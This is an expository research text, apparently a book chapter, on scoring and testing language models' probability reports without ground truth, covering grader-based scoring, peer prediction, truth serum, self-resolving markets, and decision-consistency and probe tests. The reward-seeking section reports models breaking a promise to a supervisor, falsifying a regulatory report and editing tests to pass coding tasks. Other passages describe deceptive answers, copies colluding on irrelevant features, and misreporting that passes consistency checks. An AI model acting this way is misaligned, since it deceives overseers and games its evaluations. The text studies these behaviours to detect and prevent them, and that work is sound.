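The mechanisms so far compare a report with what happened. Often nobody can make that comparison, such as when the question is what caused a fall in crime, or whether a proof too long for anyone to check is sound. A developer who still wants to score the answer has to use a substitute for the outcome, such as a grader's verdict. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model.

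A proper scoring rule elicits a belief about whatever decides the score. Suppose a model gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, but expects the grader to accept every true claim and three quarters of the false ones. The chance of acceptance is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 90%, so the best report is 90%. Reporting 60% would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.09.

### Errors a reader can correct

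Let a be the chance that the grader accepts a true claim and b the chance that it accepts a false one. If the model believes p, its best report is

q = b + (a − b)p.

If the errors are random, so that a and b are the same for every claim, a reader who knows a and b can recover the belief as (q − b)/(a − b). In the example, a report of 90% becomes 60% and a report of 89% becomes 56%, so the correction magnifies small errors in the report. The incentive to report the belief accurately is also weaker than with a perfect grader. Misstating the belief by d changes the report by only d/4, so the expected penalty is a sixteenth as large.

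Now suppose the model can foresee the grader's errors. Three quarters of the true claims and three quarters of the false ones come with a citation. The grader accepts every claim that has a citation and judges the rest correctly. Its average error rates are the same as before, but the model's best report is now 100% for a claim with a citation and its actual belief for any other. A reader who applied the old correction to a report of 60% on a claim without a citation would get −60%. For claims with citations, no correction can recover the belief, because the best report is 100% whatever the model believes.

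Training on the grader's verdicts has the same effect. As with checked outcomes, the best policy reports a frequency for each class of cases the network can tell apart, but the frequency is now how often the grader accepts the claim. The network doesn't need any concept of a grader to learn that claims with citations score well. A network that represents its grader could also adjust its answers when it learns something new about what the grader rewards.

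### Whether models follow the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models behave in this way, which they call reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model's behaviour can't show which of them it is following. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

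They did this by training the copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. Højmark and colleagues didn't state the preferences in a prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards one way of building a list in Python and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy's documents swapped the two styles. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The "grader gap" is the difference between the copies in how often they use a given style. It is positive when they follow the grader.

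The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compares four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities, with no safety training. It pairs the grader with each of three rivals (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) and pairs the rivals with one another. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each rival grew from the early to the late stages, while the gaps between the rivals changed comparatively little. The upward trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others.

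They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

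In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of these documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known tendencies. On one style choice, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for an open model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests, compared with 33 for the original model. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The o3 results also come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed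 more than the beliefs they were meant to change.

None of these tests asked for a probability. If a reward-seeking model treated forecasts the same way, it would suit a scoring rule based on the outcome, because the theory requires a reporter who responds to the reward. If a grader decided the score instead, the model would report its prediction of the grader's judgement. The report could then change when the model learned something about the grader, even if its belief about the claim stayed the same. To interpret the report, a reader would need to know what the model thinks will decide its score.

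### Scoring one report against another

Another approach is to ask several respondents and score each answer against the others. Simply paying for agreement discourages unpopular answers. Suppose half the proofs sent to a journal contain a subtle error, which 40% of reviewers notice. In a sound proof, 10% of reviewers mistakenly think they see one. A reviewer who thinks she sees an error is 80% sure that it is real, and expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%, of the other reviewers to report one. If she earns a dollar for matching a colleague, she can expect to earn more by saying that she found nothing.

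Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, instead scores a reviewer's answer by how well it predicts a colleague's. The organiser treats "I found an error" as a forecast that the colleague will report an error with probability 34%, and "I found nothing" as a forecast of 22%, because those are the probabilities a reviewer would expect after each finding. A proper scoring rule then scores the forecast against the colleague's answer. If the colleague is honest, a reviewer's expected score is highest when she gives the answer whose forecast matches her belief.

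This requires the organiser to know the figures in the example. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets what it needs from the respondents, who each give an answer and predict how the others will answer. The prediction earns a log score against the actual shares. The answer earns

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer therefore earns more if it is more common than people expected. With many honest reviewers, the scores for the answers are:

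| | Proof has an error | Proof is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting an error | 40% | 10% |
| Predicted share | 26% | 23% |
| Score for "I found an error" | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for "I found nothing" | −0.20 | 0.16 |

A reviewer who finds an error expects to score 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or 0.17, by reporting it and −0.12 by denying it. A reviewer who finds nothing expects to score 0.02 by answering honestly and −0.33 by answering falsely. The organiser also learns more by comparing reports with predictions than by taking a majority vote. Most reviewers find nothing whether or not the proof has an error, but reports of an error are more common than predicted only when it has one.

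### Agreement without information

The argument for honesty assumes that the other respondents are honest. Suppose instead that every other reviewer says "I found nothing" without opening the proof. In the 2005 scheme, "I found nothing" implies a 78% chance that a colleague will say the same, and "I found an error" implies a 66% chance that a colleague will say "I found nothing". The log scores for the two answers are then −0.25 and −0.42, so even a reviewer who finds an error scores higher by saying "I found nothing". If all the reviewers say this, each scores −0.25, which is higher than the average of −0.56 that honest reviewers would get.

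The truth serum makes empty agreement less attractive but doesn't eliminate it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) explains that respondents who all give the same answer, and predict this, score zero. But if the scores for answers and predictions have equal weight, any group's total is zero, so honest respondents don't score higher on average than these. With only two possible answers, the truth serum also can't distinguish an honest group from one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they think.

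Another problem is that similar models' answers can predict one another for reasons unrelated to the truth. If every reviewer is a copy of one language model, and all the copies misread the same line, each can honestly report an error that isn't there. The copies could also base their reports on an irrelevant feature they can all recognise. Suppose half the proofs are longer than ten pages, and every copy reports an error in exactly those. Knowing one report would then improve the log score of a forecast of another by 0.69, compared with an average of only 0.007 for the honest reviewers in the example.

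Comparing answers with predictions may help with some misconceptions. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on a benchmark of common falsehoods. But Mytsyk and colleagues also cite a 2026 warning by Yegor Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that polling models doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify errors the models share.

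### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored language models by how much one model's answer helps to predict another's. A separate model, called the expert, computes the probability of the second answer with and without access to the first. The first answer earns

ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer).

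The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. With 120,000 such pairs, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters worked better than direct ratings by a judge with 7 billion.

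Qiu and colleagues found that a weak expert often detected deception better than a strong one. They argue that an expert that can't solve the problem relies more on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. The effect varied between pairs of models. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers from Qwen2.5-3B scored higher than deceptive ones on 80% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, honest answers from the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on only 44%.

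They also proved that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if all the models start from the same probabilities. But this result covers only models that report or distort their own answers, so it doesn't rule out models coordinating on something else, such as the length of a proof. In one test, when at least two of four participants deceived, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones, while a much smaller expert did better.

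How well the scores tracked accuracy varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each accompanied by a user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times and predicted the percentage of people who would say "true". They computed the truth-serum scores within each group of 64 responses, without using the correct answers.

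With the truth serum, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4% on 100 test questions. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 5%, so the truth serum did about as well without using those answers.

It is less clear that the incentive for honest answers caused the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions reduced the share to about 9%, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the model's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues couldn't explain this reduction. Rewarding only the answers made the model give the same answer to every question. The full reward did not significantly reduce the share on the same questions in three of four other small models. In the fourth, Phi-3-mini, training eventually collapsed, and the researchers had to choose an earlier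 version by hand.

Even a reward that worked as intended would elicit only what the model believes. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the reward would preserve any errors in those beliefs.

### Letting a later forecast stand in for the outcome

A respondent with much more information than the others could serve as a substitute for the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market around this idea. Forecasters report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the final report is r, a forecaster who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

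r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the payment in a logarithmic market, with r in place of the outcome. Equivalently, a share pays r dollars, where it would normally pay $1 if the event happened.

Her best report is the value she expects r to have. If she reports honestly and later forecasters combine her report correctly with their own evidence, that value is her own belief, because she can't predict whether new evidence will raise or lower it. But she may gain by misleading them. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster has evidence that leads to a belief of either 49% or 99%, and the second has almost no evidence. If the first believes 49% and says so, the second reports about the same, and the first earns a log score of −0.69. If she instead claims 99%, the second believes her and reports about 99%, which raises her score to −0.055.

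To remove this incentive, the market scores only forecasters who are at least k reports from the end and pays the last k a flat fee. The evidence that arrives after a false report then outweighs it. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if k is large enough. Their proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, share the same starting probabilities, and have evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed, like the two polls of the same vote. It also assumes that each forecaster has some minimum amount of information.

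Uninformative agreement remains an equilibrium, but it pays nothing to anyone after the first forecaster. Another version of the market pays forecasters sooner by settling each report against the one a fixed number of places later, but it is easier to exploit. If that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each report then matches the one that decides its payment and contradicts the one before it, which earns the forecaster an unlimited amount.

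*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the design as closer to peer prediction in sequence than to an ordinary market. It also discusses a 2019 market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organisers settled the market at its final prices. The forecasts were 75% accurate, but this isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders expected the replication results to decide their payments.

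A market of copies of one language model would violate the independence assumption. Begin and colleagues found that copies tend to make the same mistakes, so more reports would add little evidence to outweigh an early false one, and the final report could repeat an error that all the copies share.

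## Testing whether a model acts on the probabilities it reports

Under a proper score, a forecaster that holds a belief and wants a high score does best by reporting that belief, but the score can't show that a particular model is such a forecaster. Even if 70% of the bills that a model gives a 70% chance of passing do pass, the model may not use that figure when it drafts a budget that depends on one of them. To find out whether 70% is the model's belief, a researcher needs evidence from outside the scoring mechanism, such as how the model budgets for the bill.

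### Whether decisions contain extra information

Yamin and colleagues compared the probabilities models reported with the decisions they made. In one session they described a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate session, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer, they described the same patient and asked for a diagnosis. They also knew whether the patient had the disease. If the reported probability is the model's belief, it should be "sufficient", meaning that among patients with the same reported probability, the diagnosis gives no further information about who is ill.

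The weather forecaster who hides her barometer reading would fail this test. She announces 30% every morning, but suppose she takes an umbrella only when the barometer is low. It rains on 50% of the days when she carries the umbrella and on 10% of the others. Someone who predicts rain from her announcements alone has an average squared error of 0.21. Taking the umbrella into account lowers the error by 19%, to 0.17.

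The test doesn't require the researcher to know what she wants. Her preferences determine how likely rain must be before she takes the umbrella. But if she believes 30% every morning, the chance of rain never gives her more reason to take it on one day than on another, so any variation in her choice must come from something unrelated to rain. Yamin and colleagues proved this for a broad class of decision makers, who choose the probability λₐ of taking each action a to maximise

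sum of λₐ × (expected utility of a) − C(λ).

The convex function C allows for random choices or a reluctance to depart from a default. The result also holds for people who are especially averse to losses or who give small probabilities too much weight.

The test also assumes that the value of an action can depend on whether it rains, but not on other features of the day. If the forecaster liked carrying an umbrella when the barometer was low, she would fail the test even if she honestly believed the chance of rain was 30%. Without this assumption, preferences could explain any pattern of choices, so the researcher could never test a belief.

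A model can also fail the test because its reports are noisy. Suppose its decisions depend on a stable underlying probability, but the figure it states varies from one request to the next. Its decisions then give information about that probability that a single report doesn't. A failure shows that the report is an incomplete summary of what the model acts on, but it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

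### Whether choices shift with the report

A model that reported and decided at random would pass the first test, because its decisions would contain no information about the patient. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether choices shift consistently as the reported probability rises. With two options, the share of patients who receive a given diagnosis should only rise or only fall.

Their models had a third option, which was to defer the decision. For each action, let d be how much more it is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. The average d of the model's choices should never fall as the reported probability rises. To see why, compare two patients, one with a higher probability of illness than the other. The decision maker could have used either patient's pattern of choices for both, but each pattern is best for its own patient. Adding these two comparisons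 cancels the cost C and leaves

(difference in probability) × (difference in average d) ≥ 0.

The researchers don't know d, so they sort the reports into five groups and use a program to search for values of d that satisfy the condition. The program fixes one action's d at 0 and another's at 1, then makes the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If this rise is still negative, no preferences can explain the choices.

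Such data can't test anything beyond these two conditions. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model meets both, some near-rational decision maker who believes exactly the reported probabilities would produce the same pattern of reports, decisions and outcomes. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it, and warn that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

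A model can pass this test even with a simple lie. Suppose it believes that three patients have a 20%, 40% and 80% chance of illness, and halves each figure when it reports. Each false report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the decision adds no information beyond the report, and the model's choices still shift consistently with its reports. A researcher who doesn't know the model's preferences would conclude that it diagnoses illness at an unusually low probability. Comparing the reports with outcomes would show that the figures are too low, but the same would be true of an honest model that underestimates risk.

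### Results for four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks used real records to diagnose heart disease and diabetes. The others used a paediatric expert's models of fever and infant crying. Each task had 200 patients, and the researchers repeated every question five times.

All 16 combinations of task and model failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much information the reports left out, the researchers trained one program to predict the illness from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error:

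| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only half of the combinations, so some of the failures may have little practical importance. But these are averages, and the improvement varied widely between tasks. On heart disease, DeepSeek-R1's decisions added slightly more to its reports than the umbrella adds to the forecaster's announcements. Recalibrating the reports didn't fix the problem, because rescaling a probability can't add missing information.

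The models did better on the second test. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices shifted strictly in one direction as the reported probability rose. In another six, the results were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never reversed. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the condition.

Another check is whether the notice about squared-error scoring changes a model's reports. If a report expresses a belief about a patient, it shouldn't depend on whether the prompt mentions a score that rewards honesty. Only Llama's reports changed noticeably.

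| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Typical change with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Two independent answers to the same question typically differ by about 1.4 times their standard deviation, so the changes in the other models' answers could be ordinary variation. The comparison doesn't show whether Llama's new answers fitted its decisions any better.

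Announcing an improper score would better test whether models respond to scoring at all. For example, if the penalty were the absolute gap between report and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would minimise her expected penalty by reporting 100%. A model that believed 70%, understood this and still reported 70% would evidently not be minimising its expected penalty.

### Decisions with known thresholds

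If a model reports half the probability it believes, a researcher can detect this by giving it a decision with a known threshold. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms. The first prompt said to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability was at least 33.3%. The second said that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that gained two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. The threshold is one third in all three, so a model that halved its reports would start screening at a stated probability of about 17%.

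The strongest models switched near the right threshold in all three forms. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. Their choices still varied with a common underlying probability, but they didn't apply it on the scale the instructions specified.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether one number per case could explain many different answers. They took 500 cases each from kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. They asked the models for three probability judgments and 13 decisions about each case. They inferred a probability from the judgments and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred one from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95%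 of the time. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

A statistical model fitted to two of the subjects and two forms of the decision could also predict choices in the third subject and the third form. This makes it less likely that the inferred number merely summarises habits specific to one kind of prompt.

Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' decisions contained little information about the truth beyond the inferred probability, with relative violations of sufficiency below 5%. Noise in single reports may therefore explain part of the failure that Yamin and colleagues found. But Smolin and Wilder inferred the probability from all 16 answers, including the decisions, which makes their test easier to pass.

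### Bets against stated beliefs

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models' bets often disagreed with the probabilities they stated. The researchers first tested whether seven models could bet sensibly on a fair coin. If the market gives heads a 25% chance, a bettor with $100 should stake all of it on heads to make the most money on average, or about $33 if they have logarithmic utility. GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5 made the best bet every time, and only the small Gemma 2 9B sometimes bet on the wrong side.

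The models then stated probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and bet on them at the site's odds. The prompt told them to bet in line with their beliefs, but no model bet on the side its stated belief favoured in more than 79% of cases. The GPT models bet against their stated beliefs in most cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet given their stated beliefs than a bet of zero would have been.

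The models saw the market's odds only when they bet, and the odds may have changed their beliefs. A model that first reports 70% might reasonably move to 50% on learning that the market's odds imply 40%. This change would make its bet smaller, as would the risk aversion measured in many models, but it should still bet on the event. Neither the change in belief nor risk aversion explains a bet on the wrong side. Random variation between sessions doesn't fully explain it either, because the direction of each model's bets under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 0.9. The models may have followed some other rule, such as always betting on the favourite.

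Pal and colleagues found weaker inconsistencies when a model could search for an answer or a user challenged it. Models were generally more likely to search when their confidence was low and to keep their answer when their confidence was high, but the relationship was far from perfect. Calibration was a poor guide to consistency, with an average rank correlation of only 0.17 across the experiments. Confidence based on token probabilities was much worse calibrated than stated confidence, yet it agreed better with the models' actions.

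These models are older than those that Smolin and Wilder tested, which may explain some of the difference. The kind of choice also matters. Smolin and Wilder asked models to recommend a decision about a patient or a bet. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to choose between answering a question and abstaining. The scoring resembled the abstention scheme of Kalai and colleagues, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 10 points, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 91%. If it is 100 points, the threshold rises to 99%.

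On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models kept answering almost everything as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100. With penalties of at least 10, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its choice of whether to answer matched what that confidence implied only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When a program instead applied the threshold to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence, nearly all of the model's losses disappeared.

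The stated confidence was therefore useful, but the models didn't use it to decide whether to answer. The points may not have worked as an incentive, or training may have given the models a strong habit of answering. If a model always answers, its choice to answer reveals almost nothing about its beliefs. Play-money stakes have a similar problem, since they may reflect betting habits as much as confidence.

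### Dutch books

Researchers can also compare a model's reports with one another, without looking at its decisions or waiting for outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar did this with Dutch books, as in the example of the model that assigned probabilities of about 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges of stock returns but 0.82, rather than their sum of about 0.78, to the combined range.

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the number of tickets bought on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

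sum of bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

A linear program finds the bets that maximise the smallest of these profits, with bet sizes totalling at most one ticket. Because it searches over every combination of bets, it finds any inconsistency among the events the researcher asked about. Adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

The guaranteed profit also equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, where size means the largest change to any one probability. In the example, the profit is 0.011. Raising the probabilities of the two smaller ranges by 0.011 each gives 0.411 and 0.394, and lowering the probability of the combined range by 0.011 gives 0.806, which matches their sum apart from rounding.

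Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate session. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model and Mistral Small 3.2 the least, and their average guaranteed profits differed about a hundredfold. Brier penalties varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216 across the models. The models' rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier penalty were still similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

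When the researchers then added a remark to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts that the user had drunk coffee that morning, its forecasts became significantly less coherent. Two of the remarks that reduced coherence the most were that the user felt optimistic and that the user had a gut feeling of 70%. A forecaster could treat a user's optimism as weak evidence about the stock, but its probabilities should still fit together. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time.

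Asking for all 14 probabilities at once reduced the guaranteed profit almost to the level that rounding would produce. The model can evidently make the figures add up when it reports them together. That doesn't make the list a better guide to its beliefs, because someone who asks about a single event gets a figure from a separate session, and a decision that depends on that event might also be based on such a figure.

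Coherent figures can be dishonest, as the forecaster who always announces 30% shows. A liar can also invent a complete set of false probabilities and keep to it, so that no Dutch book can be made against it, and a sincere reasoner may fail to notice that two of its beliefs conflict. Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs. They suggest using the linear program as a training reward, but on its own it would give the maximum reward to a model that was certain of the wrong outcome.

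Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions were consistent with their reported probabilities didn't necessarily report coherent probabilities. They tested coherence by checking whether the reported probability of illness matched the weighted average over the possible values of an unknown detail. Suppose a model reports a 50% chance of diabetes if a patient's glucose is high, a 10% chance if it is normal, and an 80% chance that it is high. Before learning her glucose level, it should report a 42% chance of diabetes (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). The models usually departed further from this rule than a simple statistical program trained on the real frequencies did.

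### Stated confidence and internal activity

A model's stated confidence can predict its choices better than it predicts whether its answers are correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence before telling them they would have a chance to withdraw the answer. The models then chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know".

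In four models that answered without reasoning first, the confidence stated in words was higher for right answers than for wrong ones only 53% to 65% of the time. Token probabilities were higher for right answers 62% to 80% of the time. But stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw an answer than whether the answer was right, by a median of 13 percentage points, compared with 2 for token probabilities. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern for stated confidence.

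Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of its correctness. But if belief is the probability that accounts for action, we would also expect reported beliefs to be closely linked to later choices. Even a mistaken belief guides action, so it can predict choices better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer but barely predicted whether the answer was right. This remainder might reflect a willingness to commit that has nothing to do with truth, or a belief based on irrelevant features of the question.

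Researchers often look for beliefs inside a network by training a probe, a small program that predicts from the network's internal activity whether a statement is true. A probe usually learns from examples that people have labelled, as did the classifier that recognised a model's right answers in the trivia experiment. Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels add outside information, so a successful probe may show what someone could learn from the activity without showing what the model itself uses.

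One way to separate the model's view from the truth is to give it a false belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false claims in models, by prompting them or by training them on invented documents. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements then classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they contradicted as false. The probes were therefore responding to something about the model, not just to whether the statements were true. But prompting also had this effect, and a model can go along with a prompt without believing it.

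Probes may also detect something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. It also cites earlier findings that such signals often generalise poorly to new datasets.

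A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that examined one position in the text at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer to multiple-choice questions only 32% of the time, while a probe that could combine information from many positions was right 88% of the time. The second kind did no better than chance when trained on random labels, so its success didn't come merely from its greater flexibility.

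Changing the internal activity can provide stronger evidence, because it tests whether the model uses what the probe has found. In Google's Gemma 4, Kumaran altered activity along a direction specific to stated confidence, and this changed how often the model later withdrew its answers. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the activity just after an answer indicated whether the model would keep it, before the prompt mentioned that choice. The direction that carried this information was nearly perpendicular to the one that indicated whether the answer was right. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones could therefore miss what guides the model's decision to keep or withdraw an answer.

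If belief is what guides action, a better method is to train the probe on one set of choices and test it on others. In principle, such a probe might expose a model that gave false reports and made decisions to match them. But the researchers would first need examples in which they knew what the model believed, and they couldn't get those from a capable deceiver's choices.
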